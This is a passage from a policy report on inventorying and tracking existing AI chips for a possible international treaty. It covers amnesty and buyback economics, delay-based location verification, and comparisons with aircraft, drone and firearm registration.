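Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a country that tries to use many chips at secret sites. Two detect chips being made secretly or removed from declared sites. At least two more, such as satellites and inspections of suspicious sites, detect chips at secret sites. The last is information from people who know about the violation.

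That count holds only if every hidden chip was either made secretly or moved from a declared site. But a company could have bought a chip openly in 2024 and never declared it. The first two layers would then have nothing to detect, which leaves about three. The lost layers include the methods that Baker considers most reliable for keeping chips out of secret sites, so the full count greatly overstates how well the system works for old chips.

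In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list finding and tracking existing chips among the tasks that need to start well before a treaty. In the meantime, they suggest that the US government closely track H100 resales and require large cloud companies to report where their AI data centers are. Universities and startups could get tax incentives for moving their chips into large data centers, or cheap access to public computing so that they would not need their own chips.

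A government could adopt these measures without an agreement with China, which makes them more practical than the full treaty. Scher and Thiergart cautiously expect that strong political support and new laws would help locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips. They also note that retrofitting chips with monitoring devices requires knowing where the chips are, so a retrofit program cannot replace an inventory.

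### Cost, property rights and small owners

The cost of buying chips depends mostly on how many are in small clusters. Buying every chip worldwide that was in a cluster below 1,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at $18,000 each, would cost about $18 billion in the more concentrated of the two cases above and $150 billion in the other. Letting owners keep their chips avoids most of this expense.

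Moving the chips out of small clusters would require as much space as three data centers the size of Colossus 1 in the concentrated case, and 28 in the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to build more data centers first, which makes the 120-day deadline look unrealistic.

Inspections would be a smaller expense, at least for large sites. Baker compared the roughly 2,900 field inspections the IAEA carried out each year in 2019 and 2020 with estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, only some of which would have advanced AI chips. A threshold of 16 H100s would bring in many more sites, which is another reason to move small clusters into shared facilities.

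Owners could object that a government has no right to take or relocate their property. Scher and colleagues reply that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Setting a fair price would be difficult, because a ban on large training runs would change what chips are worth. Owners who keep their chips under the treaty would also lose some uses of them, and it isn't clear that the government would owe them compensation for that.

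The threshold gives small owners some protection, since very few individuals have 16 H100s. Shavit would consider exempting individual buyers altogether if they held only a small share of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its plans to activities that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out nearly all small owners.

These exemptions may not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Their draft therefore restricts AI research as well as chips. A government that exempted small owners without restricting research would have to accept a growing risk from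 unregistered chips.

### Trade and military secrets

A complete chip register would be valuable to competitors and foreign militaries. For instance, details of how the chips are connected could reveal how a company trains its models. Scher and colleagues want chips consolidated partly to make it easier to disable a country's chips if it breaks the treaty, so a defense ministry could reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

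Baker replies that countries have accepted similar exposure before. Nearly all have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These cases show that the desire for secrecy need not prevent an agreement, but those governments already saw nuclear war as an urgent threat, and they were not exposing the core business of their largest companies.

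Some of the exposure from inspections is avoidable. Shavit suggests removing the storage drives from selected servers and inspecting the servers at a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data center. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be hardest to arrange. Baker and colleagues propose technical ways to check how chips are used without revealing models, data or code, but warn that many of these tools have yet to be built or tested.

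### A country that hides its own chips

Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough because they expect the United States and China to suspect each other of helping domestic companies hide chips. Foreign inspectors could compare a country's declaration with sales records, but smuggled chips would not appear in the records of lawful sales to that country. Nuclear inspectors have also had difficulty checking a country's first inventory.

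Very large clusters are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters as small as 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect agencies to have serious difficulty finding those below 100.

The earlier report by Scher and Thiergart is less optimistic. They suggest that searching for secret data centers might work if the target has more than 50,000 chips, but that a treaty should rely mainly on tracking the chips themselves. By their power figures, 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 megawatts. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a hidden AI cluster of that size could pass for an ordinary data center.

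By the estimates in Appendix D, a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might never find, could break the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher limit would make gaps in the inventory easier to tolerate, but it would allow the kind of large training runs that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

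## Economic models of exemptions, amnesties and buybacks

Economists have modeled how people respond to exemptions, disclosure offers and buybacks, mostly for cars, taxes and guns. The same models can predict which chip owners would keep old hardware longer, report it or sell it. The dollar figures in the chip examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

### Exempting old goods makes them last longer

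In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht modeled what happens when a government sets emissions standards for new cars only. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives the condition at the center of the model. An owner scraps a car if:

P − SV < P_R × R

P is the car's market value in working order, SV is its scrap value, P_R is the price of a unit of repair work, and R is the amount of repair the car needs. Suppose an old car would be worth $3,000 after a $2,700 repair and is worth $500 as scrap. The repair would add only $2,500 to its value, so the owner scraps it. If the new standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used cars, and used prices rise. A $300 rise would make the repair worthwhile and keep an older, dirtier car on the road, which is known as the Gruenspecht effect.

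Stavins also describes a simpler model that works for any machine. For a cluster of chips, its four quantities are the price of a new cluster (M), the revenue it earns each year (N), the yearly cost of running it at age t (C(t)), and the age at which its owner retires it (T). The owner keeps the cluster until running it costs as much as it earns, so C(T) = N. Competition pushes N to the level at which a new cluster's lifetime revenue just covers its price and running costs.

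Suppose a new cluster costs $10 million, and the yearly cost of running it starts at zero and grows by $0.8 million with each year of age, as parts fail and the old chips take up power and space that better ones could use. Ignoring interest, lifetime profit before the purchase price is N × T − 0.4T². Since N = 0.8T, this equals 0.4T². Setting it equal to M gives:

T = √(M ÷ 0.4)

At $10 million, the owner retires the cluster after five years. A rule that requires tracking only on new clusters raises M.

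| Tracking adds to the price of a new cluster | Price (M) | Yearly revenue (N) | Retirement age (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10 million | $4.0 million | 5.0 years |
| 10% | $11 million | $4.2 million | 5.2 years |
| 20% | $12 million | $4.4 million | 5.5 years |
| 50% | $15 million | $4.9 million | 6.1 years |

The delay is modest unless tracking is expensive. A software check that added 1% to the price would delay retirement by about nine days.

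Existing owners also profit from the rule. If tracking raises the cost of building new, competing clusters by 10%, each exempt cluster earns about $200,000 more a year. Stavins thinks such gains help explain why established companies often support strict standards for new plants, and why laws so often exempt old ones.

In Gruenspecht's model, a stricter standard can temporarily increase pollution because it delays the replacement of old cars with newer ones, which would have been cleaner even without it. This result only partly applies to chips. Without a tracking rule, new chips would usually be untracked too, so the rule would rarely leave more untracked chips in use than no rule. But an expensive requirement could leave more untracked chips in use than a cheap one. In the example, the last exempt cluster retires after 5.2 years if tracking adds 10% to the price and after 6.1 years if it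 adds 50%.

Stavins expects the worst results for goods that wear out and become obsolete slowly, such as power plants and buildings. Chips become obsolete much faster. The added incentive to keep old chips could also vanish during a chip shortage. If buyers would take every chip the factories can make, demand sets the total price of a chip and its tracking, so the seller absorbs the cost of tracking. Revenue per cluster then stays the same, and owners have no new reason to keep old chips.

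The model could also understate the problem because it assumes that buyers care only about cost. Few people want a car because it pollutes, but someone planning a secret training run would pay extra for an untracked chip. Exempt chips could then end up with the owners regulators most want to find.

### When an owner declares

An owner deciding whether to declare compares a certain cost with a possible one. Let D be the total cost of declaring, p the chance that the authority finds undeclared chips, F the penalty if it does, and L the value of the chips it would take away. An owner who declares loses D. An owner who hides loses F + L with probability p. The owner therefore declares if:

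D < p × (F + L)

*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) derives a similar condition for people with secret offshore accounts. In the model, evaders come forward if the tax, the reduced fine and the paperwork together cost less than the chance of detection times the full fine, plus the moral discomfort of continuing to evade. The condition for chips leaves out the discomfort, which is probably small for a company that smuggles deliberately.

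A hypothetical owner of 512 lawfully bought H100s, worth about $9 million, would spend $100,000 collecting serial numbers and filing reports to declare them. The fine for not declaring is $500,000, and the authority does not seize lawfully bought chips. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $50,000, so the owner doesn't declare. Declaring becomes cheaper only when the chance of detection exceeds 20%. If the law also allowed seizure, a chance of just over 1% would be enough, but few legislatures would confiscate $9 million of equipment over missing paperwork.

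A second company holds 512 diverted H100s in a country where the authority can take action against it. If fines matched the upper end of current US civil penalties, the company would owe twice the chips' value, or $18 million, if caught, and half that if it came forward. It would lose the chips either way. Declaring costs $9 million in penalties, $9 million in chips and $0.1 million in paperwork. Hiding has an expected cost of $27 million times the chance of detection, so the company declares only if that chance is above 67%.

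The table compares the cost of declaring with the expected cost of hiding under different policies, in millions of dollars. "Access" means only declared owners can get software updates and buy new chips, which is worth $1 million to each company.

| Policy | Lawful owner | Holder of diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% detection | Hides (0.1 against 0.05) | Hides (18.1 against 2.7) |
| 40% detection | Declares (0.1 against 0.2) | Hides (18.1 against 10.8) |
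| 10% detection, no penalty, must surrender diverted chips | Hides (0.1 against 0.05) | Hides (9.1 against 2.7) |
| 40% detection, no penalty, must surrender diverted chips | Declares (0.1 against 0.2) | Declares (9.1 against 10.8) |
| 10% detection, access | Declares (a net gain of 0.9) | Hides (17.1 against 2.7) |
| 10% detection, no penalty, may keep diverted chips | Hides (0.1 against 0.05) | Declares (0.1 against 2.7) |

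Lawful owners will declare their chips in exchange for access to updates and new chips, even if the authority never inspects anyone. The same offer has little effect on a company with diverted chips, which would lose far more than it gained by declaring them. An amnesty doesn't affect lawful owners, because they have committed no offense.

Neither waiving penalties nor improving detection is enough on its own to get a holder of diverted chips to declare them, but the two together are. Letting the holder keep the chips is enough even when detection is weak. It is also the most awkward concession, because it legalizes the shipments that export controls were meant to stop. A government might accept it for a cloud company in Malaysia that agreed to tracking, but probably not for a military laboratory.

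The condition assumes that owners know the rule and judge the risk correctly. A university that has never heard of the requirement won't declare its chips, however likely detection is. The penalty must also be collectable. If the holder of diverted chips were a shell company with only $1 million besides the chips, hiding them with a 40% chance of detection would have an expected cost of at most 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, and the company would no longer accept the penalty amnesty.

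Declaring can also draw attention to earlier offenses. Peter Stella's *Do Tax Amnesties Work?* describes long-term evaders who want to start paying taxes but fear that a jump in reported income would prompt an audit of earlier years. Mexico and Colombia addressed this by promising not to audit past returns if a taxpayer declared a specified increase and the new return was accurate. A chip owner who had bought several times through a smuggler would have the same worry, so an amnesty for only the latest purchase might attract nobody.

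Each owner's decision also affects the other owners' risk of being caught. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1986), in *Amnesty, Enforcement and Tax Policy*, list easier enforcement among the purposes of amnesties, because fewer offenders remain to be found. If 100 companies hold diverted chips and investigators can catch 10, each company faces a 10% risk. If 75 come forward, the risk for the remaining 25 rises to 40%. The companies in the table would therefore accept a penalty amnesty if they expected most of the others to accept it, and refuse otherwise.

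### Why an expected amnesty can backfire

In the simplest model of tax evasion, an amnesty that still charges the full tax attracts nobody. People who knew the risks and chose to evade last year have no reason to confess this year if nothing has changed. Models of amnesties therefore have to include some change between the evasion and the amnesty.

In Malik and Schwab (1991), *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, people discover how much they dislike evading taxes only after filing their returns. In Andreoni (1991), *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, they suffer a financial setback and no longer want to risk an audit. Stella focuses on a promise of stricter enforcement after the amnesty ends. Taxpayers have reason to doubt this promise, because audits are expensive and a tax authority would prefer to look strict while auditing rarely. A chip regulator's promise would be more credible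 if it had sales records or working location checks before the amnesty opened.

Beer and de Mooij (2023), in *Coming Clean on Your Taxes*, calculate how much a government can charge when detection improves. If the offer is a surprise, some evaders accept it as long as:

ν < 1 + (p₂ − p₁)(φ − 1) ÷ (1 − p₁)

Here ν is the amount a participant pays as a multiple of the tax due, φ is the multiple that someone who is caught pays, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of detection before and after detection improves. If φ is 3 and the chance of detection rises from 10% to 20%, the limit on ν is about 1.22, so the government can charge up to 22% more than the original tax. If detection doesn't improve, the limit is 1, and the program attracts people only if they pay less than honest taxpayers did.

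If everyone had foreseen both the improvement and the offer, the highest workable surcharge would drop to just under 12%, because the most hesitant evaders, who would have accepted the highest surcharges, would never have started evading.

An expected offer also encourages evasion by people who would otherwise have complied. In one of Beer and de Mooij's simulations, the share of evaders rises from 7% to 10% before the program opens and falls to 4% afterwards. They find that an expected program is worth offering only if evasion has costs beyond the lost tax, such as litigation or damage to other people's willingness to pay. Without these costs, the revenue-maximizing terms are so strict that nobody joins.

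Langenmayr explains the temptation by treating disclosure as an option, which evaders use only if the risk of detection turns out to be high. In a chip version of her model, a company would gain $3 million by buying smuggled chips and lose $20 million if caught. The chance of detection will turn out to be either 5% or 45%, with equal odds, so it is 25% on average. Without an amnesty, the expected result of buying is a loss:

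3 − 0.25 × 20 = −$2 million

Now suppose the company knows that it can settle at any time for $4 million. If the risk turns out to be low, it keeps quiet and expects to gain 3 − 0.05 × 20, or $2 million. If the risk turns out to be high, it settles and loses $1 million instead of an expected $6 million. On average it gains $0.5 million, so it buys chips that it would not otherwise have bought. A settlement price of $6 million would deter this company, but not one that stood to gain $4 million from the chips.

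In Langenmayr's model, a disclosure program can raise net revenue because evaders can document their own accounts more cheaply than investigators can. Andreoni is also fairly optimistic about permanent amnesties, because the people who cheat more when one exists are the ones likely to use it later, so the government recovers part of the loss. In his worked example, revenue rises if more than half of taxpayers were already cheating. His result depends on people disliking risk. If they cared only about average outcomes, the amnesty would have no effect.

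These arguments are weaker for chips because the economic models measure success mainly in money. A tax paid two years late, with interest, is worth about as much as one paid on time, but a smuggled cluster declared after two years may already have trained the AI model that the export controls were meant to prevent. A government that cares about how chips are used should therefore worry more about encouraging new smuggling than a tax authority does about encouraging new evasion.

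The danger is smallest if owners believe the offer will not be repeated. Malik and Schwab find that people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely, and Stella notes that calling an offer "one time only" may not stop people from expecting another. Beer and de Mooij suggest that a one-time improvement in detection could make the promise more believable. The launch of a chip registry would be such an improvement. A second amnesty a few years later would undo much of this advantage.

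Stella sees a better case in principle for a permanent reduction in penalties, which doesn't require anyone to believe a promise about the future. BIS's self-disclosure policy works roughly this way. But if such a reduction excludes people already under investigation, corrupt officials can sell them a warning in time for them to confess. This risk would be serious if a chip regulator relied on customs officers in countries where smuggling is profitable.

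### Who sells in a buyback and what they buy next

Owners sell to the government if it offers more than the item is worth to them, so a uniform price attracts the least valuable items first. Suppose a country has 1,000 H100s worth $18,000 each to their owners and 1,000 older A100s worth $5,000 each. A buyback that pays $8,000 per chip attracts only the A100s. It collects half the chips but only about 24% of the computing power, and pays $3,000 more than necessary for each chip.

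Raising the uniform price to just over $18,000 would attract all the chips at a cost of about $36 million. Paying $18,000 per H100-equivalent would attract the same chips for about $24 million, because the program would pay only $5,700 for each A100.

Setting buyback prices by computing power accounts for differences between chip models, but owners of identical chips still value them differently. A startup with idle H100s would sell before one that was using them. A group secretly training a dangerous AI model might refuse any realistic price, so the chips that matter most could be the last ones sold. This selection effect matters less if owners are legally required to sell, or if the aim is only to collect neglected chips before someone steals or resells them.

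Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, suggested that gun owners could also use buyback payments to buy newer, more effective weapons (cited in Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*). The same could happen with chips. A company that sold 100 A100s at $8,000 each could buy 44 H100s with the money. Since 100 A100s are equivalent to about 32 H100s, the company would end up with almost 40% more computing power.

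If factories are already producing at full capacity, a seller can replace chips sold in a buyback only by outbidding another buyer, so destroying the old chips reduces the world's total at least for a while. A government could also forbid sellers to buy replacements, but it would need to monitor them for years after the sale.

Mullin also predicted that repeated buybacks would make guns cheaper to own, because buyers could count on selling them to the government later. If an H100 costs $25,000 and will eventually resell for $4,000, owning it costs $21,000 before running expenses. If the owner expects a buyback at $10,000, the cost falls to $15,000, and some companies that would have rented computing power buy chips instead.

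A buyback can also attract goods that people buy only to resell. In 1974 the US Law Enforcement Assistance Administration turned down a request to fund a $50 gun buyback, partly because people could buy guns for less than $50 and turn them in at a profit. If H100s sold for $18,000 and a government announced in January that it would pay $20,000 for them in June, traders would stock up. A $200 million budget could go entirely to 10,000 chips that the program was not meant to remove. Mullin argues that gun owners may stockpile for a different reason, because they take repeated buybacks as a sign that stricter laws are coming. Chip buyers could react the same way.

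Stockpiling goods to resell in a buyback is possible only if buyers have early notice and the government accepts recently bought goods. A government can prevent it by paying only for chips that the seller owned before the announcement. But sellers would then have to prove when they acquired their chips, as they would under an exemption, and holders of smuggled chips are unlikely to have that proof or to want to show it.

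## Tests of adding tracking to chips, aircraft and drones already in use

Adding tracking to AI chips already sold could give regulators an independent check on owners' declarations. Engineers have tested location checks on a few AI chips, and the US government has required tracking to be added to aircraft and drones already in use.

### How a chip can show where it is

GPS is poorly suited to tracking AI chips. Its signals are easy to fake, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that they often can't get through data center walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends measuring signal delay instead.

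In a delay check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, which proves which chip answered. The server times the reply. Since the signal had to travel both ways, the chip's distance is at most:

½ × reply time × signal speed

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) assume that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, or about 200,000 kilometers per second, which is typical of optical fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore allows another 100 kilometers of distance.

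Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for the chip's reply over fiber, while a chip in the same city could reply in one or two. A second computer in Kuala Lumpur couldn't reply for the missing chip because it wouldn't have the key.

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little because the owner can add delay. The check can therefore clear honest owners but can't locate a chip whose owner doesn't cooperate. A regulator with a list of serial numbers would at least know which chips hadn't responded.

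The check also fails if someone extracts the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. They re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

### What the tests found

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a "rudimentary" version of the delay check that worked on H100s. The demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This test shows that a chip designed without a location feature can take part in a delay check. It is much weaker evidence that the check would be accurate across thousands of data centers or against an owner who is trying to cheat.

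Alpay and Alpay provide better figures on accuracy. They rented five Nvidia chips and tested whether a customer could check a chip's location without the manufacturer's help. For a B200, a Blackwell chip, they got results from 169 measuring points around the world and discarded one as physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed site. A V100, a generation older than the A100, was placed within 270 kilometers of its site. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

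A less dense network of 30 landmarks did much worse. With it, Alpay and Alpay could place a machine in Sofia only to within about 3,200 kilometers of the most useful landmark, and could not rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy depends more on having a landmark nearby than on the age of the chip.

Verifying an old chip's identity is harder. Alpay and Alpay identified each chip by a timing pattern in its memory. On one chip, the pattern stayed stable through six hours of heavy use. They argue that this method stops a nearby computer from answering for a distant chip. That claim seems too strong, because measuring the pattern takes far longer than sending a network signal across a continent. The nearby computer could handle the timed messages while the distant chip supplied the pattern.

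Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a software check would cost under $1 million to develop, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Spread over roughly 4.3 million Hopper chips, even the highest annual figure comes to about $3 per chip.

New hardware would take longer. Scher and Thiergart discuss a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold the chip and a separate security processor. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Technicians would also have to handle every chip, so this method suits a few high-risk sites better than all the chips already in use.

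### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia's older chips have some of the features needed for tracking. Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique private key, according to Edgeless Systems, a security software company. Nvidia began selling the H100 in late 2022 but did not release the software for the chip's confidential computing features, which use this key, until July 2023. Nvidia has therefore already added a security function to H100s after selling them.

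In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built a location check based on signal delay. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a reprint of a Reuters report, describes the check as an optional update that would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger features for proving their identity. Nvidia was still examining options for its older Hopper and Ampere chips.

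Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a free product that gives owners an inventory of their chips across data centers. The launch announcement describes monitoring of temperature, power and faults, and a daily check that each chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. It doesn't mention the delay-based location check.

| Generation | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Fleet Intelligence can verify the chip | Delay-based location check |
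|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Not listed | No | Nvidia was examining options in December 2025 |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia was examining options |
| Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes | Nvidia's first planned release |

Support is therefore weakest for the chips that have been in circulation longest. Google's and Amazon's chips would need separate software, although this matters less for chips that stay in those companies' own data centers.

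Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). As he describes it, Nvidia's private view was more confident than the SIA's public one. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. According to AI Frontiers, the company had already acknowledged by May 2025 that a system for sending limited location data was technically feasible.

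The two positions are compatible if the trade groups' real concern is scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, says the groups want the technology proven "at a global deployment scale" first, but objects that nobody can prove it at that scale without deploying it.

A staged rollout would resolve the standoff, and starting small would also limit false alarms. If a worldwide check of 6.8 million chips gave a misleading result for 0.1% of them, investigators would have 6,800 false alarms. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

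### Why optional updates leave gaps

Lawful owners, as well as holders of smuggled chips, might skip an optional location check. Some may avoid changing software on machines that work, or may run their chips in facilities without internet access. Owners willing to run the check may have to reconfigure their firewalls, because ordinary firewalls block the landmarks' messages.

Nvidia could make the check a condition of technical support or warranty repairs. Most large cloud companies would probably accept, because they depend on Nvidia to keep expensive clusters running. The condition would have less effect on holders of smuggled chips, who may never have had a valid warranty. Warranties also expire, so the oldest chips would be the hardest to cover. Nvidia's software is still optional, so nobody has tested how many owners would accept such a condition.

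Making security patches conditional on the check would reach more owners but would be riskier. A university that was slow to install the check would miss patches, leaving its chips open to hackers. Withholding warranty and support is safer because losing them mainly hurts the owner.

Some location checks need no software. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner had secretly moved 20% of a large cluster abroad, ten requests would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one missing chip. This method would work for an A100 as well as for a Blackwell chip, but only if the government already had a register of serial numbers.

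A signed reply from a working chip would also make it harder to fool inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not produce the missing chips' signatures.

### The aircraft retrofit

Tracking has been compulsory in aviation for much longer. In May 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule requiring aircraft to carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, position and altitude about once a second. Owners had until January 1, 2020, more than nine and a half years, to comply.

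The FAA applied the rule only in certain airspace, mainly around busy airports and above 10,000 feet, and did not exempt aircraft merely for being old. An old plane flown only low over farmland could go unequipped. Balloons, gliders and other aircraft built without electrical systems got partial exemptions.

Equipment and installation typically cost several thousand dollars. In September 2016 the FAA began offering a $500 rebate to owners of small single-engine planes, with funding for 20,000 rebates. Planes first registered in 2016 or later were excluded, so nobody could buy a new one to claim the money. The FAA paid only after owners made a test flight and passed an automated check of their broadcasts.

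Owners claimed about half of the rebates in the first year, and the FAA reopened the program in October 2018 with 9,792 left. The roughly 10,200 rebates claimed in the first round covered about 6% of the 160,000 private and business aircraft that the FAA thought might need the equipment. Some of the owners who claimed a rebate would have installed the equipment anyway. The rebate may have led some owners to install it sooner, but it can't have caused most installations.

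The number of equipped US aircraft grew from the low tens of thousands when the rebate opened to more than 100,000 by the end of 2020. Many owners waited until the last two years. The coverage rate is hard to state precisely because some unequipped aircraft rarely flew or never entered the restricted airspace.

Access to airspace was the stronger incentive. An owner without the equipment could still request permission for a single flight, but the FAA warned that it would rarely grant this at the busiest airports. Air traffic controllers could also see who was breaking the rule, because radar and older transponders still showed aircraft that weren't broadcasting. Chip regulators have no equivalent of radar, so they can notice that a chip hasn't responded to a location check only if it is already on a register.

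In 2019 the FAA allowed government aircraft on sensitive missions to stop broadcasting. A chip-tracking rule would probably need a similar exception for military and intelligence data centers, with some other way to account for their chips.

### Add-on modules for drones

The FAA's drone rule gave owners much less time. It was published in January 2021 and requires most drones to broadcast a Remote ID signal that includes their identity and position. Owners had until September 16, 2023, to comply. They could attach a broadcast module to an older drone, and manufacturers updated the software on some existing models. Drones without Remote ID could still fly at approved sites, and recreational drones weighing less than 250 grams were exempt.

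Days before the deadline, the FAA announced that it would not enforce the rule for another six months, because modules were in short supply and the agency had not approved enough of the special flying sites. A rule that required hardware enclosures for old chips could also be delayed if factories hadn't made enough of them by the deadline. A software update would avoid the shortage but would still take time to test.

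Remote ID also depended on police being able to use the broadcasts. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that many state, local and tribal police agencies knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA also had no firm plan or timetable for giving police real-time access to the registration data that would link a signal to a drone's owner. An owner could therefore comply fully and police might still be unable to use the information. BIS would face a similar problem if it lacked the staff to follow up on suspicious location data collected by chip makers.

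The drone rule is also harder to enforce than the aircraft rule. A small plane near a major airport needs to deal with air traffic control, but an older drone without a module can usually take off anyway. The FAA can fine the pilot or suspend a pilot's certificate, but first someone has to notice the drone and find the person flying it.

An AI chip already in use is more like the drone, because it runs without anyone's permission. Foster wants to change this with a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips. A chip would have to verify the license before it could connect, which would resemble the control over airspace that made the aircraft rule effective. But chips already sold would have to be retrofitted with the license check. A chip would keep running without the check until its owner installed the update or needed a service that required it.

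## Firearm registration: declared guns compared with estimates of the stock

A gun, like a chip already in use, works without anyone's permission, so a government that wants a list of existing guns depends on owners to declare them. Governments that have tried this know how many guns people registered but can only estimate how many existed.

### Estimating how many guns exist

*Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011), by the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, describes five ways to estimate how many guns civilians own. Researchers can count registered guns, ask experts, survey households, infer ownership from a related figure such as the share of suicides that involve guns, or borrow the ownership rate of a similar country. All five have serious weaknesses. Registers omit undeclared guns, so they can't show what share of all guns has been declared. In both Switzerland and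 Yemen, experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten. Many household surveys ask only whether anyone at home owns a gun, and owners may not want to tell a stranger.

Some published figures look more exact than they are. The Small Arms Survey's *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017* lists 284,253 unregistered guns in Albania. This figure is an expert estimate of 350,000 guns in total minus the 65,747 on the register, so it is only as accurate as that estimate.

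New Zealand has the best-documented estimate. *Estimation of Civilian-held Firearms in New Zealand* (Okur, 2025) starts from an official inquiry's figure of about 1 million guns in 1996 and adds the rifles, shotguns and pistols imported since then. Where customs and police permit data disagree, it uses the larger number. The total reached 1,638,994 by 2024, or 1,577,553 after subtracting the 61,441 guns that police collected and destroyed in a buyback and amnesty.

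This is probably too high. Okur leaves out exports and seizures, and allows for guns that wear out or get lost by deducting 1% once, at the end. But a 1% loss rate is normally a yearly rate, which implies that a typical gun lasts 100 years. Applying it every year from 1997 means using:

guns this year = 0.99 × guns last year + this year's imports

This gives about 1.27 million guns after the buyback, a fifth fewer than Okur's figure. Nobody has measured the loss rate, so either number could be wrong. Estimating the stock of AI chips requires only a few years of sales records because chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than guns.

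### The 1968 amnesty for machine guns

The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires registration of machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers and some other weapons. It originally gave existing owners 60 days to register, according to the gun magazine Recoil. Weapons that people later made or bought legally were registered in the process. The people who still had to register were therefore mainly those whose weapons were illegal, and registering meant admitting to a crime.

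Miles Haynes pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered firearm after failing to get the charge dismissed. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination is a full defense to charges of failing to register a firearm or possessing an unregistered one. The government suggested saving the law by restricting how officials could use registration information, but the Court declined.

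Later that year, Congress barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence that the person who filed it had already broken the law. It also let people register illegal weapons without penalty from November 2 to December 1, 1968, dates given by the gun-rights site The Truth About Guns. Finally, it stopped requiring people to register weapons they had obtained illegally. From then on, only lawful makers and importers could add a weapon to the register, and a seller had to apply before transferring it.

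The Court upheld the new law in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. The defendants feared that registration could expose them to prosecution for later crimes, but the justices held that the privilege does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

According to *Registration of NFA Firearms*, a handbook chapter by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the limit on using registrations as evidence applies only to individuals. *Haynes* would be a smaller obstacle to a US chip register than to a gun register, because most chip owners are companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination.

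Forgotten Weapons' *What You Didn't Know About the 1968 Machine Gun Amnesty* explains that the amnesty covered guns stolen from the military and guns with defaced serial numbers, and even let convicted felons register machine guns and keep them. Many collectors still suspected a trap or a first step toward confiscation. Owners registered more than 50,000 weapons, according to Military Trader's *Time for another Amnesty?*. Soldiers had brought many of these home from the Second World War. Nobody knows how many such weapons went unregistered, so the share registered is unknown.

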